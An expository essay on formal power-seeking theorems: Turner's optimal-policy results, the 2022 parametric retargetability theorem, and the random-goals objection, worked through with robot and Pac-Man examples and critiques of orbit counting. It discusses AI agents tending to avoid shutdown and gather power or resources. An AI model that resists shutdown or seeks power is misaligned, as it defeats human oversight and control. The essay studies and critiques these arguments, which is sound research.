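# Parametric retargetability and the random-goals objection to power-seeking theorems

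## The random-goals objection to the first power-seeking theorems

Power-seeking theorems show, roughly, that for most goals an artificial agent could have, the best course is to stay switched on and keep many options open. The random-goals objection is that a result about most possible goals has little bearing on real AI systems, because nobody draws a system's goals at random. A decision-making procedure is parametrically retargetable, roughly, if changing one of its inputs can redirect it from one set of outcomes to a larger set. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) built a more general theorem on this property in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

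Before any of these theorems, Stephen Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued informally that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. Marvin Minsky's example was a machine that turns the whole planet into computing hardware to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador replied in 2019 that such fears project human instincts onto software, because AI never had to evolve and so never acquired a drive to survive and dominate. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify this dispute by investigating whether a tendency towards power follows from optimal choice and the layout of the environment alone, without any humanlike instinct in the model.

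### A robot, two rooms and a shutdown state

The setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the chosen action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on any earlier states or actions.

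The running example in the 2019 paper has eight states, which can be pictured as the possible situations of a robot that starts in a hall. The robot can enter a left room, enter a right room, or shut itself down. Each room has an entrance and two other spots. In the right room, the robot can stay on either spot or walk back and forth between them. In the left room, it can stay on only one, because it has to step back from the other at once. The robot can't return to the hall from either room, and it can't leave shutdown.

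A policy is a rule that fixes what the robot does in every state. A reward function gives each state a number, which the robot collects whenever it is there. In later examples, a utility function gives numbers only to final outcomes. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*, so at γ = 0.5 a reward two steps ahead counts a quarter as much as an immediate one. With γ close to 1, the robot is far-sighted. An optimal policy is one that earns the largest discounted total reward.

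The optimal policy depends on the reward function. If shutdown gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, the robot should shut itself down immediately. Turner and his co-authors never denied this. They kept the rooms and the off switch fixed, varied the reward function, and looked for patterns in which policies were optimal.

### Power as average attainable value

Everyday "power" is too vague to prove things about, so Turner and colleagues took over one philosophical account of it, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V\*_R(s, γ) be the discounted total that an optimal agent would collect from state *s* onwards if its reward function were R. Let D be a probability distribution over reward functions. Then

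$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

The formula averages the best attainable total reward over the goals in D, leaves out the reward for the present state (which the agent can no longer affect), and rescales the result so that it stays finite for far-sighted agents.

In the example, suppose each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A robot in shutdown stays there forever, so its power is the average of a single draw, 1/2. A robot on one of the further spots in the right room can settle on whichever of the two has the higher reward, so its power is the average of the larger of two draws, 2/3. On the left-hand spot where settling is possible, the robot has a real choice only every other step, so its power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as the robot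 becomes more far-sighted, but it always stays above the 1/2 for shutdown.

This definition mentions no other agents, so a robot can gain power in this sense without taking any from anyone. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet understand formally when power-seeking policies disempower others. The definition also does not guarantee that the optimal choice is the one that gains power. On the podcast AXRP in September 2021, Turner described someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot, and who could spend a step upgrading the device to reach that spot as well. The upgrade adds power, but for nearly every destination the best plan is to skip it and go directly.

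### From independent rewards to permutations

*Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, the earliest version of the result, relied on the kind of random draw used above, with each state's reward drawn independently from the same distribution. This strong assumption makes the robot as likely to want to be in the left room as to want to be off, before anyone has said what the robot is for. Turner tried to relax it in a post, *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, which at first contained proof sketches for other distributions. He later removed them because he came to think the real theorems would look different.

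The version that Turner and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021 covers any distribution over reward functions, including the limiting case of a reward function that is known exactly. It uses permutations, which relabel the states so that one state's reward goes to another. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all its permuted versions, and a distribution over reward functions has an orbit in the same way. A comparison holds for "most" distributions if, within every orbit, at least as many members satisfy it strictly as satisfy its reverse.

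The theorems also need a way to compare regions of the environment. Each policy produces a visit pattern, which records how much (discounted) time the robot spends in each state. The right room contains a copy of the left room because we can swap the labels of left-hand and right-hand states, leaving the other labels alone, so that every pattern available on the left becomes one available on the right. The left room does not contain a copy of the right room, because the right room has two places to settle and the left room has only one.

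If a reward function makes going left strictly better than going right, applying the swap gives one that makes going right strictly better. The swap sends different reward functions to different permuted versions, so no orbit can contain more members that favour left than members that favour right. Turner and colleagues use this argument to prove that a state with more options has at least as much power under most distributions, and that an action leading to more options is optimal at least as often, provided the agent has no other route into either region. Both results hold at every discount rate, but they require one region to fit exactly inside the other, which rarely happens in real environments. A further theorem covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward. It requires only the places where the agent can end up to match, which is a much easier condition to satisfy.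 Since shutdown is a single place with no exit, such agents tend to end up somewhere else.

The count is easy to do by hand. Consider a reward function that pays 1 in one state and 0 in the other seven. Its orbit has eight members, one for each place to put the 1. If the 1 is on shutdown, shutdown is best. If it is on any of the four spots beyond the entrances, some room is best. If it is on the hall or an entrance, where the robot never returns once it has left, everything ties in the long run. Staying on beats shutdown by four to one. (Left and right come out level in this particular orbit, two against two, which "at least as many" allows.)

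### The objection

A theorem that covers any distribution D over reward functions may seem to already answer the random-goals objection, because designers who have a view about the robot's reward function can express that view as D and the result still applies.

The theorem does apply, but its conclusion is about the orbit of D. Suppose the designers are 90 per cent sure that the robot's reward function gives 1 for shutdown and nothing for anything else, and assign the remaining 10 per cent to a reward of 1 for one spot in the right room. A far-sighted optimal robot with a goal drawn from this prior will very probably shut down. The orbit of the prior has 56 members. Staying on is likelier to be optimal than shutdown in 40 of them, shutdown is likelier in 10, and 6 are ties. The theorem therefore holds, by four to one again, even though the designers' actual prior is one of the 10 that favour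 shutdown. The orbit has a single member, and the result describes the agent at hand, only if relabelling leaves the prior unchanged, as with the independent draws of the early version. The later theorem is more general, but for any lopsided prior its conclusion is about many other priors that nobody holds.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "most" weights every member of an orbit equally, though people may be more likely to specify some members than others. In their discussion, they add that designers usually try to write good reward functions, but reply that it may still be hard to specify one that gives no incentive for bad power-seeking. Turner went further on AXRP, guessing that only a vanishingly small share of real-world objectives would avoid very bad results if an agent maximised them competently. He may be right about how hard good objectives are to write, but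 the orbit count gives his view little independent support, because someone could accept the whole proof and still think the task fairly easy.

In its strongest form, the objection requires only symmetry-breaking, meaning that whatever produces a system's goal, whether an engineer's intention or the training data, makes some members of an orbit far likelier than others. It is sometimes put as if it required faith in the designers, which makes it easier to dismiss than it should be. Mistakes don't make the goals equally likely, because mistakes have a pattern too. An engineer who wants parcels delivered may well end up with a robot that values speed too much. She is much less likely to end up with one that swaps the values she places on a parcel on the doorstep and a parcel in the river, yet the orbit contains both goals and each counts once. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental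 convergence and power-seeking*, presses the point by asking whether an agent could easily have had the permuted values.

The objection removes a reason to expect power-seeking, but it gives no reason to expect safety. Symmetry-breaking can go in either direction, and a training process might favour power-seeking goals by more than the count suggests.

### Most goals, this system's goal, and the degree of danger

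How far the random-goals objection weakens the case for power-seeking depends on the claim at issue, and discussions of power-seeking tend to conflate several claims. Thorstad finds that Bostrom does this when he moves from saying that certain means would help with a wide range of goals to saying that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those means. This section therefore considers three claims separately.

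Turner and colleagues prove that most goals favour power within their model, with "most" defined by orbits. The random-goals objection does not refute this result, though a critic can still say that counting permutations is an uninteresting way to measure "most".

Another is that a given system will probably have a goal of this kind. The objection applies fully here, because inferring that probability from the share of such goals requires a prior over the goals that training or design might produce. The theorem works for every prior because it doesn't choose one.

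The last claim is that the system will act on such a goal to a dangerous degree. Random goals are only part of the problem with this claim. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, a system could find more options useful and still not want them if getting them meant disempowering humanity. Thorstad thinks advocates need a separate and much stronger argument for that outcome. The 2021 results fall well short of this. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they state plainly that they have not proved that superintelligent systems would seek power.

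### What a more general theorem promised

In the same AXRP interview, Turner said that the paper by itself should not much change anyone's estimate of real-world risk, because it deals with optimal policies and with agents that observe the whole state of the world. No trained system is optimal at anything complicated, and an agent that does only fairly well might not tend to seek power. He added that he had unpublished results for a wide range of decision-making procedures, and that optimality did not seem to cause the effect.

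Those results became the 2022 theorem. Turner and Tadepalli also wanted it because, as they say in a footnote, the reward function used in training need not describe the trained agent's goal. Reward changes a network's parameters during training, and the finished network may generalise in ways that have little to do with maximising reward. If so, a theorem about optimal policies for most reward functions is about the wrong policies and the wrong goals. The 2022 theorem needs no optimal agent and no probability distribution over goals. It depends on whether permuting an input can redirect the procedure from one set of outcomes to a larger one. The input can be a reward function, a utility function or just a number that nobody would call a goal.

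The theorem's statement no longer mentions goals, but its conclusion is still about "most" settings of the input. Without goals in the statement, the objection about randomly drawn goals seems not to apply, but does the theorem need the same assumption about its parameters?

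## Pac-Man and the ghost: the retargetability theorem step by step

Turner and Tadepalli introduce their theorem with an example from the game Pac-Man. Pac-Man stands at a junction. If he goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can go on to eat either a cherry or an apple. For simplicity, these are the only three ways the game can end. The set A contains only death, and the set B contains the cherry and the apple.

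A procedure determines which of the three endings occurs. It takes a targeting parameter θ as input, and Turner and Tadepalli write p(X | θ) for the probability that the resulting ending is in the set X. In their first case, θ is a utility function, and the procedure picks the ending with the highest utility. If death has the highest utility, p(A | θ) is 1 and p(B | θ) is 0.

### Six utility functions

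Suppose the utilities are 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to distribute them over the three endings.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Where the row comes from | Ending picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | first starting point | death (A) |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | swap death and cherry | cherry (B) |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | swap death and apple | apple (B) |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | second starting point | death (A) |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | swap death and cherry | cherry (B) |
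| 5 | 0 | 10 | swap death and apple | apple (B) |

Pac-Man dies under two of the six utility functions and eats fruit under the other four. This follows quickly from the fact that the 10 can go to any of three outcomes, two of which are fruit, but the table uses a longer argument because it generalises. Below each utility function that favours death, the table lists two that favour fruit, each a single swap away, and no fruit row appears twice. This is enough to show that at least twice as many utility functions favour fruit as favour death.

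The argument is useful when nobody can write out the table. If the procedure trains a neural network on a given reward function, filling in a single row takes a whole training run, and there are far more rows than anyone could fill in. Turner and Tadepalli want to reason about what most inputs lead to, even when working out the result of any particular input is impractical.

### Orbits and retargeting

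The six rows are the orbit of the utility function in the first row. Let Θ be the set of parameters the procedure accepts, and let S_d be the set of all permutations of d items. With three endings, d is 3 and there are six permutations. As with reward functions, the orbit of θ consists of its permuted versions φ·θ that are in Θ, for φ in S_d. An orbit has fewer than six members here if some utilities are equal. The utilities 10, 0 and 0 have only three arrangements, one favouring death and two favouring fruit. The utilities 5, 5 and 5 have a single arrangement, which is a tie.

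An orbit-level tendency of strength n towards B means that, for every θ in Θ,

$$\left|\{\theta'\in\text{Orbit}(\theta): p(B\mid\theta')>p(A\mid\theta')\}\right|\;\ge\; n\,\left|\{\theta'\in\text{Orbit}(\theta): p(B\mid\theta')<p(A\mid\theta')\}\right|$$

where the bars stand for the number of members in a set. Ties count on neither side. The definition of "most" in the 2021 paper is the special case n = 1. The Pac-Man procedure has a tendency of strength 2.

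The simplest property that produces such a tendency is one that Turner and Tadepalli call simple retargetability. A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if there is one permutation φ that turns every parameter favouring A into a parameter favouring B:

$$p(A\mid\theta)>p(B\mid\theta)\;\Longrightarrow\; p(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)<p(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta)\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta$$

Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry does this. Whenever death has the highest utility, the swap hands it to the cherry.

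The same φ has to work for every θ. Suppose the input is a number from 1 to 6, where 6 leads to fruit and every other number leads to death. For each of the five deadly numbers, some permutation turns it into 6 and so redirects the procedure to fruit, but death is still five times as common as fruit. No single permutation turns all five numbers into 6, so the procedure isn't simply retargetable and the theorem doesn't cover it. For the same reason, no permutation can retarget the original Pac-Man procedure from fruit back to death, because it would have to map four utility functions to only two.

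One permutation guarantees only n = 1. For a larger n, the definition asks for n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ, which may differ from one orbit to the next but stay the same within an orbit. They have to meet three conditions for every member θ^A of the orbit that favours A:

1. Each of the n permuted parameters φᵢ·θ^A favours B.
2. Each of them belongs to Θ, so that the procedure accepts it.
3. Two different permutations never lead to the same parameter, even if they start from different members. That is, φᵢ·θ^A ≠ φⱼ·θ′ whenever i ≠ j and θ′ is any member that favours A.

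In the Pac-Man table, one permutation swaps death with the cherry and the other swaps death with the apple. Applying each permutation to the two rows that favour death gives four different rows in total, all favouring fruit, so n is 2.

### The theorem and its proof

By Theorem 3.6 of the paper, if a procedure is retargetable from A to B via n permutations, then in every orbit the parameters favouring B outnumber those favouring A by at least n to one.

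To prove it, take any orbit and let k be the number of its members that favour A. If k is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, apply φ₁ to all k of them. Since φ₁ is a permutation and can be undone, it sends these k parameters to k different parameters. The new parameters belong to the same orbit, because permuting a member of an orbit gives another member. They all favour B by the first condition, and the procedure accepts them all by the second.

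Now do the same with φ₂, then φ₃, and so on up to φₙ. Each permutation gives another batch of k parameters favouring B. By the third condition, no parameter appears in two batches. Together the batches hold n times k different parameters, so at least that many members of the orbit favour B. In symbols, with O_A and O_B for the members favouring A and B,

$$|O_B|\;\ge\;\left|\bigcup_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i\cdot O_A\right|\;=\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\phi_i\cdot O_A|\;=\;n\,|O_A|$$

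So at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit either favours B or is a tie. For Pac-Man this bound is two thirds, which matches the table.

In the 2021 paper, Turner and his co-authors conjectured that the tendency grows in proportion to the number of options. If the right-hand route offers 500 times as many options as the left-hand one, the reward functions that favour it should outnumber the others by at least 500 to one. The 2022 paper proves this for optimal agents, and the theorem above gives a ratio for any procedure that meets the three conditions.

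Turner and Tadepalli construct a small function to show what can go wrong without the third condition, when the permuted parameters coincide. The parameters are the six arrangements of 1, 2 and 3 over death, cherry and apple. The function favours death at (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1), and fruit at the other three. Swapping the numbers for death and the cherry turns each arrangement that favours death into one that favours fruit, and so does swapping the numbers for death and the apple. Fruit still doesn't win by two to one, because these six swaps produce only three different arrangements, each twice. For example, (3, 1, 2) comes from (1, 3, 2) by the first swap and from (2, 1, 3) by the second.

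This function is simply retargetable from death to fruit, and also from fruit to death, because applying either swap twice restores the original. A procedure can therefore be retargetable and still split evenly between the two. The tendency appears only when there are more outcomes to redirect the procedure to than to redirect it from.

### A parameter that is only a number

The proof does not require θ to be a utility function. To show how simple the parameter can be, Turner and Tadepalli give a procedure that takes a whole number from 1 to 6. If the number is 1, Pac-Man goes to the ghost. Otherwise, he goes for the fruit.

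The permutations now rearrange the six numbers instead of the three endings, and all six numbers form one orbit. Swapping 1, the only deadly parameter, with any of the other five numbers turns it into a harmless one. The five swaps lead to five different numbers, so n is 5, and the theorem gives a five-to-one tendency towards fruit. Counting the faces of the die would give the same ratio more simply. Nobody would say that this Pac-Man wants anything, or that the number is his goal.

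The paper's contrasting case is a procedure that picks death whatever the parameter. Every parameter favours A and no permutation changes that, so the procedure is not retargetable. Less intuitively, a procedure that always picks fruit counts as retargetable from A to B, even though nothing can redirect it. No parameter favours A, so the condition "every parameter favouring A can be turned into one favouring B" is trivially true. Turner and Tadepalli apply the same reasoning to a procedure that ignores its parameter and picks one of the three endings at random, because it reaches fruit with probability two thirds under every parameter.

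In the number example, the theorem's ratio is five to one, even though there are only twice as many fruit endings as deadly ones, because the ratio depends only on how the procedure assigns numbers to the two sets of outcomes. If the rule were reversed, so that 1 led to fruit and the other five numbers led to the ghost, the procedure would be retargetable from fruit to death via five permutations. The same theorem would then give a five to one tendency to die, even though fewer endings are deadly.

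The theorem itself contains nothing about power, or about one set of outcomes being larger than another. Set size matters in the utility case because the procedure uses only the utilities of the three endings. Swapping two endings' utilities therefore swaps their chances, and each extra ending in B gives one more permutation. Turner and Tadepalli prove that this holds for a wide class of rules based on expected utility, including some that don't pick the best outcome. The claim about power in their title depends on a second step. Pac-Man can reach the larger set only by staying alive, and staying alive keeps his options open, which is what they mean by seeking power. Anyone who applies the theorem to a new procedure has to show that its inputs favour the larger set in this way, because calling the procedure "retargetable" doesn't establish that.

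### What the count leaves out

The proof needs no assumption about how parameters are drawn, which settles a question carried over from the 2021 theorems. It compares the sizes of two sets of parameters and doesn't depend on how often anyone uses a given parameter or how likely training is to produce it.

This makes the theorem hard to dispute, but it also limits what one can conclude from it. Suppose a dial sets the number from 1 to 6, and someone has glued it to 1. Pac-Man dies every time, but the theorem remains true because the other five positions would have saved him. If a fair die sets the number instead, he survives five times out of six, but that probability comes from the die being fair. A designer who chooses the parameter on purpose is closer to the person who glued the dial than to a fair die.

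Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge the gap in a footnote, where they explain that they call the basic property "simple" partly because it does not yet take into account which parameters are plausible. The fuller definition can reflect plausibility only through its second condition, by leaving parameters out of Θ. If Pac-Man's designers rule out every utility function that ranks death first, no parameter favours A, and the tendency towards fruit holds trivially. If they instead rule out every utility function that doesn't rank death first, each swap leads outside Θ, the condition fails, and the theorem doesn't apply. Because a parameter is either in Θ or outside it, one that the procedure accepts but nobody would ever choose counts as much as the one in use.

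The count also ignores how strongly a parameter favours one side. This makes no difference for a procedure that always picks the highest utility, because each parameter then makes one outcome certain (ties aside). But suppose that the number 1 makes death certain, while each of the other five numbers gives fruit a 51 per cent chance and death 49 per cent. The procedure is still retargetable via five permutations, and five of the six parameters still favour fruit. Yet if a fair die chose the parameter, Pac-Man would go to the ghost 57.5 per cent of the time. So even if all parameters are equally likely, the outcome that most of them favour may not be the more likely one.

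One reader of the forum post that Turner and Tadepalli's paper accompanied found the result impressive but wrote that it was not clear how to think about power-seeking at the level of orbits. The complaint seems fair, because a tendency across an orbit is neither a probability nor a fact about any one agent, although everyday words such as "tend" and "incentivise" suggest both.

### Options that beat each other in a circle

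Another reader raised a more technical problem in the same comments. The paper writes the orbit-level tendency with a "greater than or equal" sign, which suggests that one can chain comparisons together. If most parameters favour X over Y, and most favour Y over Z, then most should favour X over Z. The commenter showed that this can fail, with a procedure that has three options and three parameters:

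| | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Option 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Option 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Each entry is a score for how strongly the parameter at the top favours the option on the left. Every column adds up to 6, so dividing by 6 turns the scores into probabilities. All three parameters belong to one orbit. Option 1 beats option 2 under the second and third parameters, option 2 beats option 3 under the first and third, and option 3 beats option 1 under the first and second. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle. The same pattern occurs in Condorcet's paradox, with three voters' rankings in place of the three parameters.

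The theorem still holds. The procedure is retargetable via two permutations from option 2 to option 1, from 3 to 2 and from 1 to 3, and each two-to-one count is correct. (The comment writes these arrows the other way round, apparently by a slip.) The mistake is to read the result as a ranking on which most parameters agree. The commenter suspected that Turner and Tadepalli had noticed this, because their appendix proves only a limited form of transitivity. If most parameters favour B over A, the tendency survives replacing B with something at least as likely under every parameter, or replacing A with something no more likely under any parameter. It therefore survives adding a strawberry to the fruit that Pac-Man can reach, as long as this doesn't lower his chance of getting some fruit under any parameter. But if most parameters favour B over A and most favour C over B, it doesn't follow that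 most favour C over A.

The commenter's repair was to add up the scores over the orbit instead of counting wins. B then stands above A with strength n if, for every orbit,

$$\sum_{\theta'}p(B\mid\theta')\;\ge\;n\sum_{\theta'}p(A\mid\theta')$$

where each sum runs over the members of the orbit for which the two values differ. In the matrix, every option has a total of 6, so all three come out level and the circle disappears. With n = 1 the new relation is transitive, because it amounts to comparing totals, and the commenter claimed that it never runs in a circle for larger n either.

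Proving such a result requires a stronger kind of retargetability. The permutation must turn a parameter that favours A by a margin c into one that favours B by at least c, not just into one that favours B. The procedure with the 51 per cent chances fails because a margin of 1 for A becomes a margin of only 0.02 for B. The procedure that picks the highest utility passes because the swap reverses the margin exactly.

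Turner called this "a nice contribution" and agreed with the parts he could verify in about ten minutes. He liked the stronger retargetability condition and thought that another hour of work, mostly on fleshing out the example and justifying the claims, would make a good post. The commenter had also guessed that many or all of the main power-seeking results already held in the stronger form. This is clearest for optimal agents. When a function takes only the values 0 and 1, such as whether a set contains the best option, each win adds 1 to the lead, so counting wins and comparing totals agree when n is 1. The commenter later found that the original relation is transitive for every such function, but warned that rules which give intermediate probabilities might not translate as easily.

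The sum over orbits reappears in *Natural Abstraction* (2023), the commenter's follow-up post on whether many different agents would come to use the same concepts. The commenter returned to the thread to explain that the sum captures the preferences shared by every distribution over utility functions that the permutations leave unchanged. This is easy to see when n is 1, since dividing an orbit's total by its number of members gives the average probability of an outcome when each member is equally likely. The repaired relation can rank outcomes consistently, and it rules out the 51 per cent case, because it weights a parameter and all its permuted versions equally. The critics of the first theorems objected to using this weighting to predict what a real system will do.

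## Satisficers, utility minimizers and random choosers

So far, whenever Pac-Man's parameter was a utility function, he was a maximizer, always picking the ending with the highest utility. Turner and Tadepalli prove that agents also tend towards the larger set of outcomes when they accept any result that is good enough, look for the worst result, or pick a result at random.

### Lotteries and copies

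Real choices rarely guarantee an outcome, so their general result covers agents that choose among outcome lotteries. With d possible outcomes, an outcome lottery x is a list of d probabilities that add up to 1. With the outcomes ordered death, cherry, apple, certain death is (1, 0, 0) and an equal chance of either fruit is (0, ½, ½). The expected utility of a lottery, written x·u, is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. If death, cherry and apple have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the fruit lottery has an expected utility of 2.5. The visit patterns in the 2021 theorems also become lotteries over states when rescaled to add up to 1.

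Let C be the set of all lotteries the agent can choose from, and let A and B be parts of C. Then B contains n copies of A if there are permutations φ₁, …, φₙ, each of which undoes itself when applied twice, such that

$$\phi_i\cdot A = B_i\subseteq B \quad\text{for every } i,\qquad \phi_i\cdot B_j=B_j\quad\text{whenever } i\neq j$$

Each permutation φᵢ swaps labels so that A becomes a subset of B, and leaves unchanged the subsets that the other permutations produce. In the Pac-Man example, swapping death with the cherry turns {death} into {cherry} and leaves {apple} unchanged, while swapping death with the apple turns {death} into {apple} and leaves {cherry} unchanged. The fruit set therefore contains two copies of the death set. A larger set may contain no copy of a smaller one if its lotteries have different probabilities.

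### Any rule that looks only at expected utility

Turner and Tadepalli call a procedure EU-determined if the chance it gives to a set X depends only on how many options X and C contain and on the expected utilities of those options. Their Theorem A.13 shows that every such procedure has an orbit-level tendency of strength n towards B if B contains n copies of A and the n permutations that produce those copies only rearrange the options in C.

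The condition on C is easy to violate. Suppose Pac-Man can also take a gamble between death and the apple. Swapping death with the cherry turns this gamble into one between the cherry and the apple, which isn't one of his options, so the theorem no longer applies.

The proof rests on two facts. If we relabel the outcomes in a lottery and in the utility function together, the expected utility stays the same, so an EU-determined procedure gives Bᵢ under φᵢ·u exactly the chance it gave A under u. And a set is never less likely than one of its own parts. For any utility function u that favours A, it follows that

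$$p(B\mid\phi_i\cdot u)\ge p(B_i\mid\phi_i\cdot u)=p(A\mid u)>p(B\mid u)\ge p(B_i\mid u)=p(A\mid\phi_i\cdot u)$$

so the permuted utility function favours B. It is also a legitimate input, because any list of d numbers is.

It remains to show that two permutations never lead to the same utility function. Suppose φ₁·u and φ₂·u′ both equal w, where u and u′ favour A. The chance of B₁ under w equals the chance of A under u. But φ₂ leaves B₁ alone, so the chance of B₁ under w also equals its chance under u′, which is lower than the chance of A under u′. A is therefore less likely under u than under u′. The same argument with B₂ shows the opposite, which is a contradiction. The definition of copies requires each permutation to leave the others' parts in place so that this argument works.

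Proposition A.11 lists seven rules that have the tendency:

- picking an option with the highest expected utility, where a set counts as optimal if it contains such an option
- picking at random among the options tied for highest
- picking an option with the lowest expected utility
- Boltzmann choice, where an option's chance is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility divided by a "temperature" T
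- drawing k options at random, repeats allowed, and taking the best of them
- satisficing, which here means picking at random among all options worth at least a threshold t
- quantilizing, which here means drawing at random from the top fraction q of the options

For the first six, the proposition also covers probability distributions over utility functions, as the 2021 theorems did, but for quantilizers it covers only single utility functions.

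### Four rules at the same junction

The table below gives the chance of fruit under four of these rules, for the same six utility functions. The Boltzmann chooser has a temperature of 1 and the satisficer has a threshold of 3.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Maximizer | Minimizer | Boltzmann | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
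| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| | | **Average** | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Minimizing u is the same as maximizing −u, so the minimizer's column is as expected. For the Boltzmann chooser, utilities of 10, 5 and 0 become weights of about 22,026, 148 and 1, so he nearly always does what the maximizer does. At higher temperatures the weights are closer together. Above a temperature of about 10.4, fruit is more likely than death under all six utility functions, including the two that rank death first.

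The satisficer's threshold has a similar effect. If it is 0 or below, every ending is good enough, and he picks fruit two times in three whatever his utilities are. If it is above 5 and at most 10, only the best ending is good enough, so he behaves like the maximizer. If it is 3, two endings are good enough, and he chooses each with probability 1/2.

### Two wins and four ties

Turner and Tadepalli claim, in the caption to their version of this table, that for each rule two thirds of the permutations make fruit strictly more likely than death. This is true for the maximizer, the minimizer and the Boltzmann chooser but not for the satisficer, although the table's entries are correct. For the satisficer, fruit is strictly more likely in only two of the six rows, where death is worth 0 and falls below the threshold. In the other four, death and one fruit both meet the threshold, so death and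 fruit each have probability one half.

The proposition still holds because the definition of an orbit-level tendency counts only the utility functions that strictly favour one outcome over the other. Two favour fruit and none favour death, and 2 is at least n times 0 for any n, so the satisficer meets the definition in this orbit whatever n is. The satisficer is retargetable from death to fruit here only in the trivial sense that no utility function in the orbit favours death. Other orbits test the rule more. With utilities of 10, 0 and 0, the satisficer behaves like the maximizer, so one arrangement does favour death.

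Ties can affect the maximizer too. If the utilities are 10, 10 and 0, the orbit has only three arrangements. One puts both tens on fruit, and the other two leave death tied with a fruit for the highest utility, so the maximizer strictly favours fruit in only a third of the orbit.

The two thirds in the caption does correctly describe the satisficer's average chance of eating fruit. He gets fruit for certain in two rows and half the time in four, which makes (2 × 1 + 4 × ½)/6 = 2/3. The other averages agree because each ending takes each position in the ranking equally often over the six rows, and none of the rules depends on which ending is which. All three endings therefore have the same average chance, which is one third because Pac-Man always reaches one of them.

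Averages therefore seem better than counts of wins for comparing these rules. Counts of wins give four to two for the maximizer and two to nothing for the satisficer. The proposal to add up chances over the orbit came from a commenter on Turner and Tadepalli's forum post, who left out ties to match the original definition but noted a case for including them. With ties included, all four rules favour fruit by exactly two to one.

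### Where the even chances come from

The usual idea of satisficing doesn't include the assumption that the satisficer tosses a coin to choose. The philosopher Tenenbaum (2015) formulates satisficing as a permission to choose any option at least as good as some acceptable one, even if a better one is available. This doesn't settle which of the permitted options the satisficer takes.

Suppose Pac-Man checks the endings in a fixed order, death first, and takes the first one worth at least 3. He now dies in the four rows where death is worth 5 or 10 and eats fruit in the other two. He therefore dies in two-thirds of the orbit, even though his threshold and utilities are the same as before. The theorem doesn't cover him because his choice depends on both the order of the endings and their utilities.

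Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximizers, can fall outside the proposition in the same way. A quantilizer draws from the top fraction q of a base distribution over the options, which the proposition requires to be uniform. With q set to 2/3, a uniform quantilizer reproduces the satisficer's column. With q set to 1, a quantilizer draws from its whole base distribution, and if that distribution gives death a 90 per cent probability, Pac-Man dies 90 per cent of the time under every utility function. Imitating human behaviour can skew choices in a similar way, without reference to utility.

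The "EU-determined" condition is therefore a strong assumption in itself. The procedure has to ignore how familiar an option is, how easy it is to find, what people normally do, and everything else except the option's expected utility. This indifference lets the proof treat every ending alike.

### Is every such rule easy to get wrong?

Turner argued from this generality that alignment (getting an AI system to do what people intend) is hard in the expected-utility framework mainly because all such procedures are so easy to retarget, not because they maximize too hard. If B contains n copies of A and most of B is bad, then for every setting that goes well there are at least n that go badly. Combining rules does not help. A procedure that tosses a coin to choose between Boltzmann choice and satisficing still depends only on expected utilities, so the theorem covers it too.

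A milder decision rule doesn't remove the tendency. But people's mistakes have a pattern, so the number of bad settings is a poor guide to how easy the rule is to get wrong. The minimizer and the maximizer have the same orbit-level tendency, both favouring fruit by four to two, yet they give opposite results for the goals that a sensible person would choose. If a designer who wants Pac-Man to live gives death the lowest utility, the maximizer always eats fruit and the minimizer always dies.

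The random chooser counts as retargetable although he ignores his parameter. In his case, by contrast, the chance of fruit is the same under every prior over utility functions, so the random-goals objection doesn't apply. The result depends only on there being two outcomes with fruit and one with death, and on the procedure itself giving each outcome an equal chance.

Between these extremes, the less the utility function controls the choice, the more the result depends on chance within the procedure rather than on random goals. This can make satisficing worse than maximizing. If a designer assigns a utility of 10 to a safe plan and 5 to each of 999 plans that involve seizing power, a maximizer picks the safe plan. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks it once in a thousand times, even though the designer ranked the plans correctly. In this case the worry about satisficers holds without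 random goals, provided that the satisficer is equally likely to choose any acceptable plan. The designer could fix the problem by raising the threshold above 5, but that requires some knowledge of the dangerous plans' utilities.

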